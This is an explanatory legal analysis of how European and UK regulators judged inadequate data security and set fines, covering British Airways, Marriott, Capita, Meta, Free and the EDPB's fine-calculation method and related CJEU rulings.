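The Court of Justice held in 2024 that a supervisory authority need not use its corrective powers in every case of breach, as SCL's *CJEU rules that a supervisory authority is not required to exercise a corrective power* (2024) reports. In that case, an employee of a German savings bank had looked at a customer's data several times without authorisation, and the bank had disciplined her. An infringement may therefore lead to compensation without a fine, and an authority can also fine a company for poor security even if nobody can prove damage.

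It is less clear who bears the burden of proof when an authority imposes a fine. The Court's answer in the Bulgarian case formally covers only actions for damages, but the judges derived it from "a rule of general application" (paragraph 53), and regulators enforce the same accountability provisions. An authority can order a company to show how it protected its data. Because a fine is a punishment, however, the company can probably invoke the presumption of innocence if the evidence remains uncertain. An authority therefore has a stronger case if it identifies particular failings, such as a missing login check or an alert that nobody followed up, than if it relies on gaps in the company's evidence.

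## British Airways, Marriott and Capita: how the UK regulator found security inadequate

The UK regulator, the ICO, relied on particular failings of this kind when it fined three large companies after data thefts. It fined British Airways (BA) £20 million and the hotel group Marriott £18.4 million in October 2020, and the outsourcing company Capita £14 million in October 2025. The ICO decided the first two cases while the EU's GDPR still applied in the UK, so it acted as lead authority and consulted the other European regulators concerned. It decided the Capita case under the UK's version of the law.

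### What British Airways had left undone

An intruder had access to BA's systems from 22 June to 5 September 2018, and BA learned of the theft only when an outsider reported it. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2020), the intruder may have obtained the personal data of about 429,612 people. For 244,000 of them, the data included names, addresses, payment card numbers and security codes.

The ICO divided the attack into eight steps and asked what BA could have done to prevent or limit each one. It did not expect BA to have adopted every measure it named. For the first step, it listed three measures and said any one would have been appropriate. The table shows the main gaps and the ICO's evidence on each.

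| Missing safeguard | Evidence that it was known | Evidence that it was available and affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor login for all remote access | BA's own policy of October 2017; US government guidance of 2016 | Mature technology that BA already used for most of its remote applications |
| Limits on the software that remote users could run | The software supplier's security guide of 2016; ICO guidance since 2014 | Free tools in the Microsoft system that BA already used |
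| Secure storage of administrators' passwords | National Cyber Security Centre guidance of February 2018 | Tools in the same Microsoft system |
| Alerts for risky changes to user accounts | Microsoft's published advice; international security standards | BA could monitor the riskiest actions without monitoring everything |
| Removal of card data that BA did not need | The payment card industry's security standard | BA already reviewed new code, but not for this problem |
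| Alerts for unauthorised changes to the website | The same standard, which calls for checks at least weekly | The card industry already expected merchants to have such software |

BA pointed out that some of the official guidance was not binding. The ICO agreed, but used the guidance as evidence of what a competent company would have known in 2018.

The ICO relied mainly on BA's own documents when it assessed the company's use of multi-factor login. BA's policy required multi-factor login for "all remote network access", but 13 of the 243 applications that staff and contractors could reach through its remote gateway did not have it. BA said that a risk assessment had justified the exception, but it could not find a copy. The ICO concluded that it was therefore impossible to say whether BA had considered the risk, the state of the art or the cost. It suggested that BA could instead have accepted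 connections only from approved internet addresses. When BA replied that this was unworkable because its users were spread around the world, the ICO answered that BA would then have needed some other safeguard, and that there was no evidence it had looked for one.

From December 2015, BA's systems recorded customers' card details in readable form, for no business purpose, because developers had switched on a testing feature and forgotten to switch it off. BA deleted each record after 95 days, which limited the exposure to about 108,000 cards. BA blamed human error, but the ICO faulted the company because its testing and reviews had not caught the mistake in more than two years, even when the GDPR came into force.

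The ICO wrote that BA could have introduced multi-factor login or an alternative "without excessive cost", and made the same point about protecting passwords, but it gave no cost estimates. It had little need to, since several of the tools came free with software BA already owned. The case therefore did not test whether a company may leave out a necessary measure because it is very expensive.

### The hindsight objection

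BA argued that the ICO had applied an "unduly high standard" with the benefit of hindsight. It said the intruder was sophisticated and might have found another way in if BA had blocked the first. It also wanted credit for its security as a whole, including its preparations for the GDPR, and suggested that airlines should not have to meet the same security standards as other industries.

The ICO accepted that it must avoid "reasoning purely with the benefit of hindsight". It had to consider the risks BA knew about or could reasonably have foreseen, and the measures BA could and should have had in place. It found that BA still failed this test. Many of the intruder's methods were well known, and a company of BA's size had to expect attacks. More rigorous testing, such as a simulated attack from inside the network, would probably have revealed many of the problems beforehand. While preparing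 for the GDPR, BA had found none of the weaknesses the intruder used. The ICO also rejected a special standard for airlines, because BA's measures had to suit the data it held.

The ICO considered the possibility of another route irrelevant because the infringement was the poor security that the attack had exposed. It therefore dated the infringement from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, four weeks before the intruder gained access. The Court of Justice later ruled in the Bulgarian tax agency case that controllers could contest causation, so BA's argument might have helped it more against a customer's claim for damages than against a fine.

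The ICO's reply is convincing on logins and passwords, where the official guidance and BA's own policy predated the attack, but less so on how the ICO chose what to examine. An intruder goes where the defences are weak, so an investigator who follows the same path will find weaknesses at every step and see little of the defences that worked. The ICO said it had considered BA's security as a whole, but explained its view in only two paragraphs. Good protection elsewhere is little comfort to customers whose card details have been stolen, but following the intruder's path makes it hard to tell a generally careful company with a few bad gaps from a careless one.

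### Marriott and the systems it bought

The Marriott intrusion lasted far longer. It began in 2014 at Starwood, a hotel group that Marriott bought in September 2016, and went unnoticed until September 2018, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Marriott penalty notice* (2020). It exposed about 339 million guest records, including unencrypted passport numbers. The ICO penalised Marriott only for the period from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, to 17 September 2018.

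The ICO identified four main failings at Marriott, according to Hunton's *ICO Fines Marriott International £18.4 Million for Security Breach* (2020). Marriott did not adequately monitor its most powerful user accounts or its databases, failed to restrict what could run on critical systems, and left some personal data unencrypted.

The ICO cited standards from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to show what Marriott should have known. Marriott had followed the payment card industry's standard, but the ICO replied that guidance on one type of data did not reduce the company's responsibility for "all of the personal data it holds", according to Clifford Chance's *Information Commissioner imposes second significantly reduced GDPR penalty* (2020). Card industry rules were not designed to protect passport numbers. Marriott already encrypted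 some of its data, so it would have struggled to argue that encryption was unknown or impractical.

Marriott also pointed out that it had outsourced its information security to the consultancy Accenture. Bird & Bird's *Information Commissioner fines Marriott International Inc. £18.4 million* reports that the ICO rejected this as a way to reduce its responsibility. Marriott remained the controller despite hiring a specialist. It could not rely on having inherited the problem either. By May 2018 it had owned Starwood for more than a year and a half, and the ICO expected it to keep checking the systems it had bought.

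### How £282 million became £38 million

In July 2019 the ICO announced that it intended to fine BA £183.39 million and Marriott £99.2 million. Fifteen months later it fined each company less than a fifth of the proposed amount. The table shows the steps from the proposed fines to the final ones, in millions of pounds. ITPro's *Marriott International fined £18.4m for 2014 data breach* gives the intermediate figures for Marriott.

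| | British Airways | Marriott |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed fine, July 2019 | 183.39 | 99.2 |
| New starting amount | 30 | 28 |
| After a 20% reduction for mitigating factors | 24 | 22.4 |
| After a £4 million reduction for the pandemic | 20 | 18.4 |

Faegre Drinker's *Marriott Cyberattack Fine Reduced as ICO Shifts Penalty Policy* (2020) links the reduction in Marriott's fine to cooperation, mitigating factors and a new approach to turnover. These factors did not contribute equally, as the lower starting amount accounts for about 94% of the total reduction in BA's fine and 88% of the reduction in Marriott's.

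That change followed a dispute about turnover. The ICO had prepared the proposed BA fine using an unpublished draft procedure that linked penalties to a company's turnover. Orrick's *Exemplary and Record-Breaking* (2020) put the proposed fine at about 1.5% of BA's worldwide turnover for 2018. The proposed fine is exactly 1.5% of the 2017 turnover given in the final notice, £12.226 billion, which suggests that the ICO chose a percentage and multiplied. BA argued that the ICO could not lawfully apply an unpublished procedure, and that turnover had "no meaningful relationship to the wrong in issue". In December 2019 the ICO agreed not to use the procedure. It still treated turnover as one of several main factors, because a fine that would deter a small business might not deter an airline.

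The ICO denied that £183.39 million was the starting point for its final calculation. It explained which factors it had used to reach £30 million, but not how much weight it gave each one. BA complained that nobody could check such a figure. The ICO replied that a company was entitled to know the relevant factors but not to be able to predict the exact sum. Bird & Bird similarly note that the ICO did not explain how it arrived at £28 million for Marriott. The EDPB did not adopt its common method for calculating fines until 2023.

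The companies also won some smaller points. The ICO first dated the end of BA's infringement to 16 November 2018, when BA finished installing a new monitoring tool, but later moved the date back to 5 September. It also dropped a finding that BA had breached the duty to design data protection into its systems. Clifford Chance explain that it dropped a finding that Marriott had reported its data breach too late. These concessions may have affected the starting amounts, but they seem too small to explain reductions of this size.

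BA wanted the ICO to reduce the fine further. It cited fines under the previous UK law, which capped them at £500,000, and fines elsewhere in Europe, including a much smaller one on the Bulgarian tax agency, whose breach affected about 14 times as many people. The ICO said that the old cap no longer applied, that European regulators had decided few cases so far, and that each case depended on its facts.

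The ICO gave the 20% reduction for what BA did after discovering the theft. Within 90 minutes, BA had stopped the data from leaving, and it notified the ICO and most affected customers the next day. It offered to reimburse customers' losses and pay for credit monitoring, which more than 40,000 people accepted, and it cooperated fully with the investigation. The ICO also took into account the damage to BA's reputation, which would itself have some deterrent effect. It refused to deduct BA's spending on consultants, lawyers and repairs.

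BA warned that large fines would discourage companies from reporting breaches. The ICO thought this unlikely, because concealing a breach can increase a fine and BA had just received a reduction for prompt reporting. That answer is reasonable for a breach that will probably come to light anyway, but less convincing when a company thinks nobody else will find out.

BA asked for a large reduction or no fine at all because of the pandemic. The ICO examined the finances of BA and its parent company and concluded that the fine would not cause hardship. It still took off £4 million under a general policy of leniency during the pandemic. Marriott received the same reduction, so the pandemic explains only a small part of either result.

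### Capita's slow response to an alert

The attack on Capita began on 22 March 2023, when an employee unintentionally downloaded a malicious file. Capita's security system raised a high-priority alert within ten minutes and took some automatic action, according to INCIBE's *The United Kingdom fines Capita £14 million due to the cyber incident*. Capita aimed to respond to such alerts within an hour but took 58 hours to isolate the device. The intruders stole data about 6,656,037 people, including the members of more than 300 pension schemes, and then locked Capita's staff out of its systems. Some of the stolen data concerned people's finances or criminal records.

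At Capita, a safeguard had worked, but nobody acted on it in time. Clifford Chance's *ICO fines Capita for UK GDPR infringements following March 2023 data breach* (2025) draws lessons about staffing security teams, following internal policies and closing the gaps that penetration tests reveal, in which a company pays specialists to try to break into its systems. Testers had warned Capita at least three times about weak controls on administrators' accounts, but it had not fixed them. The ICO advised other organisations to share test findings across the business so that one department's discovery can protect the rest.

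Capita would have found it even harder than BA did to argue that the ICO was judging it with hindsight. The ICO had to use published guidance to show that BA should have known about several of its weaknesses, but Capita's own testers had reported one of Capita's most important weaknesses. The alert also gave Capita a chance to limit the damage while the attack was still in progress.

The ICO told Capita in April 2025 that it planned a £45 million fine. Capita sent its arguments in June, and the two sides settled on 10 October, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach*. The ICO took account of improvements since the attack, support for the people affected and Capita's work with other regulators. Capita admitted liability and agreed not to appeal, according to London Loves Business' *ICO fines Capita £14m for data breach*. The final fine was £14 million,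 69% below the proposal, with £8 million for the parent company and £6 million for its pensions subsidiary.

The three fines were not proportional to the number of people affected. BA paid about £47 per person affected and Capita about £2, while Marriott paid about 5p per guest record. A company can therefore learn little about its own likely fine from the number of people affected in an earlier case.

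Capita may still have to pay compensation. Mondaq reports a High Court claim against the company on behalf of 3,973 people. Capita's admission of liability could make its security harder to defend in court.

### What counted as proof

The ICO began each investigation after a breach, by which time the weaknesses had often existed for years. BA had been storing card details by mistake since 2015, and an intruder had been active in Starwood's systems since 2014. A company with equally poor security but no breach would probably not have been investigated.

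Once it had opened a case, the ICO looked mainly for basic measures that the company had left out. Measures such as multi-factor login and protected passwords were already well established, so the ICO did not need to settle difficult questions about the newest technology. Similar failings recur in later cases. Alston & Bird compare Capita with the ICO's 2025 actions against the software company Advanced, the law firm DPP Law and the genetic testing company 23andMe, all of which had gaps in multi-factor login.

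The ICO's most persuasive evidence often came from the companies themselves. BA had a policy that it did not follow, and Capita had test results and an alert that it did not act on quickly enough. Such documents show that the company knew about the risk and had decided what response was appropriate. They also largely rebut the objection that the ICO was judging in hindsight, because the company had them before the theft.

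No tribunal has tested the regulator's reasoning in these three cases, because BA and Marriott paid without admitting liability and Capita settled. A tribunal might have asked for firmer evidence on cost or a clearer explanation of the starting amounts for the fines, but it would have been less likely to excuse storing administrators' passwords in a readable file.

Using internal documents in this way could discourage companies from writing strict policies or commissioning thorough tests, since both can later be used against them. But having no records is also risky, as BA found when it could not produce its risk assessment. The ICO accepted that BA might have justified leaving multi-factor login off some applications if it had properly assessed the risk and used another suitable safeguard.

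## Meta in Ireland and Free in France: fines for passwords, access tokens and remote access

In March 2022 Ireland's DPC fined Meta €17 million because its records were insufficient, without finding that its security had been inadequate. Poor record-keeping had also hurt British Airways, which weakened its defence by losing one risk assessment. Meta later received three larger fines over other data breaches at Facebook and Instagram, bringing the total to €624 million. Of that, €75 million (12%) was for violating the GDPR's security duty in Article 32 and the matching principle in Article 5(1)(f), while €505 million was for violating the design duty in Article 25.

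| Decision | What happened | People affected | Time to decision | Articles infringed and fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Twelve breaches, nearly all from software bugs | Not published | 3 years 3 months after Meta reported the last breach | 5(2) and 24(1), accountability: €17 million |
| November 2022 | Outsiders collected profile data in bulk | About 86 million in the EU | 3 years 3 months after Meta fixed the flaw | 25(1), design, and 25(2), default settings: €265 million |
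| September 2024 | Meta stored passwords in readable form | Tens of millions in the EU | 5 years 8 months after discovery | 5(1)(f) and 32(1), security: €75 million; 33(1), late notification: €8 million; 33(5), documentation: €8 million |
| December 2024 | Attackers stole access tokens | About 3 million accounts in Europe | 6 years 2 months after the attack | 25(1), design: €130 million; 25(2), default settings: €110 million; 33(3), incomplete notification: €8 million; 33(5), documentation: €3 million |

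### Twelve breaches and too few records

Between June and December 2018, Meta, then named Facebook, reported twelve breaches to the DPC. Software bugs caused eleven of them, and a misconfigured server caused the other. One bug let people see posts by users who had blocked them. Another gave outside apps access to photos that users had not agreed to share, and a third made some private Instagram accounts public.

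The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2022) accepted that the GDPR does not require perfect security. Meta argued that bugs are an inherent risk in a codebase as large as its own. It described seven layers of protection, including automated scanning, mandatory review of every code change by a second engineer, and rewards for outsiders who report bugs. Meta said these had caught thousands of vulnerabilities, so missing twelve was a sign that the system worked. The DPC agreed that the measures resembled industry best practice and could in principle have been enough.

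The DPC also wanted evidence that staff had applied them. Meta mostly sent undated summary pages from its intranet. It supplied a chart of risk assessments planned for late 2018, but none of the assessments. It also supplied an independent audit of Workplace, a product for businesses, which did not cover Instagram. Meta's incident plan told staff to document each incident from detection to mitigation. When the DPC asked for the minimum data that another internal standard required, Meta replied that the information was spread over various documents, and pointed to the chronologies it had written for the inquiry. Meta's outside lawyers had hired an expert to review its security, but Meta treated the review as legally privileged and never handed over a report.

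Meta objected that the law left it wide discretion over how to demonstrate compliance, that the Data Protection Commission's (DPC) expectations were unrealistic, and that nobody had published adequate guidance by 2018. The DPC answered that other platforms of similar scale had produced records to demonstrate compliance. It was much less flexible about proof than about which safeguards Meta used. Its investigators had said they would accept alternatives to the published standards if Meta gave reasons.

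The investigators wanted Helen Dixon, then the Data Protection Commissioner, to find that Meta had also breached the security duty. She declined because the evidence did not establish that Meta's security had been inadequate, but added that she was not finding it adequate either (paragraph 130). When she set the fine, she therefore could not count any harm the twelve breaches had caused users against Meta, since the missing records had not caused it. Dixon still chose the top of her range of €9 million to €17 million, partly because the Hamburg, Polish and Hungarian authorities had pressed for a fine that would deter a company with Meta's turnover.

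Meta described the penalty as being for old record-keeping practices, not for failing to protect people's information. That fairly describes the legal finding, but the gaps in the records were also why the DPC could not tell whether the protection had worked.

### Scraped contact details

In April 2021 personal data on 533 million Facebook users, including phone numbers, birth dates and email addresses, appeared on a hacker forum. About 86 million of them were in the EU, according to Bertuzzi's *Meta Sanctioned With €265m Over Data Scraping Practices*. Facebook said at the time that the data was old and that it had patched the vulnerability in August 2019.

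The Data Protection Commission (2022) opened an inquiry on 14 April 2021, prompted by media reports. The inquiry examined Facebook's search function and the contact importers in Messenger and Instagram. A contact importer lets users upload the phone numbers in their address book and find the matching accounts. Scrapers, who collect data from websites automatically, could submit numbers in bulk and record the profiles that came back without having to break into a server.

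The design duty suits such a case better than the security duty, because the importers worked largely as Meta had built them and the weakness was how much data a stranger could get from them. Article 25(1) covers choices made at the design stage. Article 25(2) requires a controller, by default, to process only the data necessary for each purpose and to ensure that personal data do not become accessible to an indefinite number of people without the user's intervention.

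The DPC found that Meta had breached both paragraphs. Besides fining Meta, it reprimanded the company and ordered it to take specified remedial steps by a deadline, according to the EDPB's *Irish Supervisory Authority announces decision in Facebook “Data Scraping” inquiry*. The Law Society of Ireland's *Meta slapped with fine of €265 million for data breaches* reports that the other European authorities agreed with the outcome.

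### Passwords in readable logs

The passwords case is the only one of the four in which the DPC found a breach of Article 32. Meta normally stores passwords in scrambled form, so that neither staff nor intruders can read them. In January 2019 it discovered that it had been recording some in plain text. Silicon Republic's *Meta fined €91m by DPC for improperly storing passwords* (2024) reports that between 200 million and 600 million passwords were stored this way in a system that employees could access. Tens of millions belonged to EU users of Facebook Lite, a slimmed-down version of the app.

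In its summary of the decision, the Data Protection Commission (2024) traces the error to a missing filter. Meta had software that filtered passwords out of data before its systems recorded it. Meta did not run this filter on the Facebook Lite server because it intended the data to go first to another server that had the filter. After code changes in November and December 2018, the Lite server began recording data directly. The DPC called the missing filter a sign of "a serious and systemic failure".

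Meta could hardly argue that the filter was too expensive or too new, because it already used the filter elsewhere and added one to the Lite server after the discovery. Its own policy and generally recognised industry standards both prohibited storing passwords in plain text. British Airways had made a similar mistake with card details.

Meta and the Data Protection Commission (DPC) disagreed mostly about whether Meta had anything to report. Meta argued that the episode was not a personal data breach and that, even if it was, it was unlikely to put anyone at risk, because an internal investigation had found no evidence of abuse. The DPC rejected both arguments. It found that the disclosure was unauthorised even without an outside attacker, because employees with no legitimate reason to see the passwords could see them. It also found that Meta had lost control of the data, because it did not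 know it was storing them, and that it could not reasonably have ruled out the risks within the 72-hour notification period. Meta told the DPC on 21 March 2019, 49 days after it found the larger batch.

Meta also said it had no duty to document a breach because, in its own assessment, there had been none. If that were right, a company could escape the documentation duty by misjudging the incident. The DPC explained that records made at the time show what a controller understood when it discovered the problem, and prevent it from inventing a justification later.

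### Stolen access tokens

An access token is a coded identifier that lets a service recognise a user without asking for the password each time. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* explains how attackers obtained other people's tokens. Facebook's "View As" feature showed users how their own page looked to someone else. From July 2017, a user who opened a new video uploader through this feature, together with a tool for birthday greetings, received a token that gave full access to that other person's profile. The user could then repeat the process from that profile to gain access to another.

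Attackers automated this between 14 and 28 September 2018 and reached about 29 million accounts worldwide. Facebook's security staff noticed an unusual rise in video uploads, removed the feature and notified the DPC on 28 September. According to the Data Protection Commission's (2024) announcement of the fines, the exposed data included religion, workplace and children's data.

Meta notified promptly this time, but its notification left out facts that it could and should have included, and it did not properly record the breach at the time. The fines for these two failings came to €11 million. The other €240 million was for design, because the tokens gave far broader access than showing a page or uploading a video required, and Meta had not used other, more suitable measures to make the processing secure.

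Meta said it had acted immediately to fix the problem and would appeal, SecurityWeek reported. Under Irish law, a company has 28 days to appeal such a decision, and the DPC cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it.

### Why design and documentation carried most of the fines

The €17 million decision shows most clearly why an authority might avoid relying on the security duty, because it may lack evidence. To fine a company under Article 32, an authority has to establish that the company's measures fell short, whereas under Article 5(2) it only has to find that the company cannot demonstrate that they were sufficient. Without Article 5(2), a large company with complicated systems and poor records might be harder to fine than a small one with simple systems. But a company with excellent security can also fail the Article 5(2) test, and Meta may have been such a company.

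Failures to notify and document a breach are even easier to prove. The DPC first had to decide whether a breach had occurred, and then needed to know when Meta discovered the passwords, when it reported them and whether it had kept any record.

Controllers also have less room to argue about expense under these duties because Articles 5(2), 25(2) and 33, unlike Articles 32 and 25(1), do not mention cost. Even under Article 32, the Data Protection Commission follows the EDPB's strict reading of cost.

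Article 25 differs from Article 32 mainly in which decisions an authority can criticise. In the token case, the design duty in Article 25(1) allowed the DPC to criticise Meta's 2017 decision to launch a feature that issued such powerful tokens, as well as the defences in place when the attackers arrived. Both articles still require an authority to judge whether measures were appropriate, and the DPC's finding that Meta failed to make its processing "secure against attack" could also have been made under Article 32. Fines do not explain the preference for Article 25, since both articles have the same ceiling of 2% of turnover.

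Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) still applies the security duty where the facts support it. In August 2026 it fined Ireland's health service €300,000 for poor security of paper medical records, with separate fines of €30,000 for failures in notifying the authority and €15,000 for failures in informing the people affected.

### Free and Free Mobile

In January 2026, France's CNIL fined the mobile operator Free Mobile €27 million and its sister company Free, an internet provider, €15 million. It based its main finding against both directly on Article 32. In October 2024, an intruder had entered their systems and reached data on 24 million subscriber contracts, including bank account numbers for people who were customers of both companies. More than 2,500 people complained to the CNIL.

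The CNIL found that the login procedure for the companies' virtual private network, the encrypted connection that staff used when working from home, was not robust enough. It also found that the companies' measures for detecting abnormal behaviour on their systems did not work. The CNIL acknowledged that no company can eliminate every risk, but it considered secure login and working detection basic precautions that would have made the attack harder. The British cases had involved both weaknesses too.

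The CNIL also made two lesser findings. The companies' email to customers violated Article 34 because it left out information people needed to understand the consequences and protect themselves. Free Mobile had also kept data on former subscribers for longer than it could justify, so the intruder found data the company should no longer have held. The CNIL gave both companies three months to finish the security improvements they had begun during the investigation. Free said it would appeal to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

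The French case took about fifteen months from intrusion to fine, while the access token cases took more than six years. Most of the delay came inside the Irish procedure, before the DPC consulted other countries' regulators. The DPC sent them its draft on the passwords in June 2024 and its drafts on the tokens that September. They raised no objections, and it adopted each final decision about three months after sending the draft. In the €17 million case, the Irish procedure included a draft inquiry report, a final report and a preliminary draft decision, with Meta commenting on both drafts, before any other authority saw the result.

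### The minimum both authorities enforced

Neither regulator drew up a list of compulsory measures, and the DPC expressly denied imposing one. For some failings, however, the companies could offer almost nothing in justification. The DPC would not accept readable passwords, however good Meta's other defences were, and the CNIL took the same view of weak remote login and of monitoring that missed an intruder. All of these failings involved familiar technology, and Meta already owned the filter it had failed to install.

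The token case is less clear-cut. Limiting each token to the task it serves is an old principle of computer security, but the flaw appeared only when three features interacted, and a careful engineer reviewing any one of them could have missed it. Meta made a similar argument in the earlier case, saying that nobody could test every possible interaction in its software. The DPC replied that it had asked to see the risk assessments Meta said it had carried out, and had never asked for tests of every interaction.

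## How the size of a fine is worked out

Once an authority has found that a company's measures fell short, it has to turn that finding into a sum of money. Data protection authorities in the EU have had a common method for this since 2023, in the EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Identify the conduct, and decide whether it is one case or several.
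2. Set a starting amount from the type of breach, its seriousness and the company's turnover.
3. Raise or lower that amount for aggravating and mitigating factors.
4. Apply the legal maximum.
5. Check that the result is effective, proportionate and dissuasive, and adjust it if necessary.

The EDPB wants authorities to start from similar figures but does not expect the final fines to be similar, and an authority may still choose any sum up to the maximum. The authority should explain how serious it thought the breach was, which turnover it used and which other factors it applied, but it does not have to publish the starting amount or put a number on each factor. British Airways complained that nobody could check the ICO's figure, and a company fined under the EDPB's method could make the same complaint.

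### One breach or several

A single failure often breaks several rules. If the breaches arise from the same or linked processing operations, Article 83(3) of the GDPR limits the total fine to "the amount specified for the gravest infringement". The EDPB takes this to mean the legal maximum for the gravest breach, not the fine that would have been imposed for that breach alone, so the lesser breaches can still increase the total fine up to that maximum.

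Authorities fine unrelated failures separately, with no joint limit. In one of the EDPB's examples, an authority inspects a company and finds that it had no procedure for reviewing its website's security, gave employees too little information about their data and did not report a breach of its suppliers' data. The only link between these failures is that the authority found them in the same inspection.

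### The starting amount

The authority first identifies which maximum applies: 2% of turnover (or €10 million, if higher) under Article 32, or 4% (or €20 million) under the security principle in Article 5(1)(f).

The authority then decides whether the seriousness of the breach is low, medium or high. It considers what the company did and for how long, how many people it affected and how badly, what kind of data was involved, and whether the company acted deliberately or negligently. Negligence is at best a neutral factor. Each level of seriousness has a range for the starting amount:

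- **Low:** 0 to 10% of the legal maximum
- **Medium:** 10 to 20%
- **High:** 20 to 100%

The EDPB illustrates the medium level with a hospital that had strict rules on access to patient files but did not update staff access rights when people changed departments. At least 150 of its 3,500 staff could open files they no longer needed. The hospital knew of only 16 cases of staff doing so, but the authority also counted the 20,000 patients whose files had been exposed. It gave weight to the sensitivity of health data too. The hospital's other security policies did not change the assessment, because the GDPR required them anyway.

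For smaller companies, the authority may then reduce the starting amount to a percentage of the original figure.

| Annual turnover | Share of the starting amount that remains |
|---|---|
| Up to €2 million | 0.2 to 0.4% |
| €2 million to €10 million | 0.3 to 2% |
| €10 million to €50 million | 1.5 to 10% |
| €50 million to €100 million | 8 to 20% |
| €100 million to €250 million | 15 to 50% |
| €250 million to €500 million | 40 to 100% |
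| Above €500 million | No reduction |

The reductions stop at €500 million because above that figure the percentage maximum exceeds the fixed one. The maximum then grows with the company, so the starting amount does too.

### How safeguards count twice

In the third step, the authority looks at the company's conduct before and after the breach. Earlier infringements and profits from the breach can raise the fine, while help for the people affected can lower it. The EDPB gives no percentages for these factors, but its hypothetical examples suggest modest changes. For a sports club that scans customers' faces two years after being fined for scanning their fingerprints, the starting amount rises from €2 million to €2.6 million. For a car rental company that helps customers replace their exposed driving licences, the amount falls from €260,000 to €225,000.

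Companies get no credit for a clean record, ordinary cooperation or reporting a breach they were legally required to report. In 2020, however, the ICO counted prompt reporting among its reasons for reducing British Airways' fine.

In a security case, the authority considers a company's safeguards twice. Inadequate safeguards are the infringement, and under Article 83(2)(d) the authority also takes into account the measures the company adopted under Articles 25 and 32 when it assesses the company's degree of responsibility. It asks how far the company "did what it could be expected to do", and examines documents showing when the company introduced each measure and how it applied it.

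The EDPB expects the answer either to increase the fine or to make no difference. Only a company that went "above and beyond" its obligations can expect a reduction. That will be rare in an Article 32 case, because the authority has found that the company did less than the law required. A company that sold data without permission but kept it very secure might have a better chance of a reduction.

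The EDPB limits this double role by telling authorities to take each of the GDPR's criteria into account only once, and not to count the same circumstances again in the final check. Suppose an authority rates a breach as highly serious mainly because the company had no multi-factor login. If it then increased the fine for the company's degree of responsibility, citing only the missing login, the company could reasonably object. The increase would be easier to defend if the authority cited something new, such as a tester's warning that managers had ignored. But a company may struggle to prove double counting when the authority doesn't have to disclose the weight of each factor.

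### The maximum and the final check

The percentage maximum depends on turnover in the financial year before the authority's final decision, not the year of the breach. A long investigation therefore raises the maximum for a growing company. This could matter in cases like the one over Facebook's access tokens, which took more than six years.

In the final check, the authority may increase a fine that seems too small to deter the company or others like it. It may also reduce a disproportionate fine, but the EDPB makes it difficult for a company to get a reduction by arguing that it can't afford to pay. The company must supply five years of financial data, as well as projections, and show that the fine would threaten its survival and destroy most of the value of its assets. Poor finances alone are not enough, because lower fines for struggling companies would give them an unfair advantage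 over better-run competitors.

### A worked fine for a company with €10 billion of turnover

A hypothetical company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion has a security failure that exposes its customers' data. Its maximum fine would be €200 million for breaching Article 32 and €400 million for breaching Article 5(1)(f). The table shows the possible starting amounts.

| Seriousness | Article 32 | Article 5(1)(f) |
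|---|---|---|
| Low | €0 to €20 million | €0 to €40 million |
| Medium | €20 million to €40 million | €40 million to €80 million |
| High | €40 million to €200 million | €80 million to €400 million |

The authority rates the breach as medium in seriousness and chooses the middle of the range, which is €30 million under Article 32 or €60 million under Article 5(1)(f). It adds 20% of this starting amount because the company had a similar breach three years earlier, and subtracts 10% of it because the company quickly paid for customers' credit monitoring. The fine is then €33 million or €66 million. Both are well below the maximum and the company can easily pay, so the last two steps don't change the fine.

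The choice of article has doubled the fine on the same facts. A company in this position would probably argue that Article 32 displaces the general principle in Article 5 because it is more specific. The EDPB accepts that a specific provision can displace a principle when the two overlap completely, but it regards the Article 5 principles as broader than the detailed duties and says the answer depends on the circumstances. Its examples of fines for poor security all use the 2% tier. Authorities have nonetheless charged companies under both articles together, as the Irish DPC did with Meta over its passwords.

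The level of seriousness can matter even more. If the authority moved this case from medium to high, the starting amount under Article 32 could be anywhere from €40 million to €200 million, and the EDPB gives little guidance on where in that range it should fall. The same starting amount can also fall in different ranges depending on which article applies. Based on the turnover in the ICO's notice, the £30 million starting amount for British Airways was about 12% of the Article 32 maximum (2% of turnover), which would put it in the EDPB's medium range. It was only about 6% of the Article 5(1)(f) maximum (4% of turnover), which would put it in the low range.

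### Why authorities must show fault

An authority must establish that a company was at fault before it calculates a fine. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) decided this in a case about a German property company, which Berlin's data protection commissioner had fined €14.5 million in 2019 for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. A Berlin court threw out the fine in 2021 because, according to Compliance Week, German law required that blame be attached to a specific individual or executive.

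In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU ruled that an authority can fine a company without identifying the person responsible for the infringement, and that the company is liable for anyone acting on its behalf, even if its managers took no part (Pingen, 2024, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines*). But the court rejected strict liability, so the authority must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently.

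Fault is fairly easy to establish. A company is at fault if it "could not have been unaware" that its conduct infringed the law, whether or not it realised this, as IEU Monitoring reports. Clyde & Co's *GDPR fines* (2023) traces the test to EU competition law and also describes the threshold as low. A company that ignored its own security policy or its testers' warnings would have little hope of avoiding a finding of fault. The fault requirement offers more protection to a company that chose a new safeguard in good faith when no guidance existed and experts disagreed about what was adequate.

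### Whose turnover counts

A second ruling concerned ILVA, a Danish furniture retailer that belongs to the much larger Lars Larsen Group. Prosecutors accused ILVA of GDPR breaches involving 350,000 customers. According to Slaughter and May's *Calculating GDPR fines for corporate groups*, the prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner (about €200,000) based on the group's turnover, but the court of first instance considered only ILVA's own turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. The case went to court because Denmark, unlike most member states, does not let its data protection authority impose fines directly.

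On 13 February 2025 the CJEU ruled that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking". In competition law, this term covers all the companies that form one economic unit, usually because a parent company controls the others. Ropes & Gray's *What the European Court of Justice's Ruling on Parental Liability* notes that the whole undertaking's turnover counts even if the parent had nothing to do with the infringement. McCann FitzGerald's *Quite the "undertaking"* points out that the group's size does not affect whether an authority may impose a fine.

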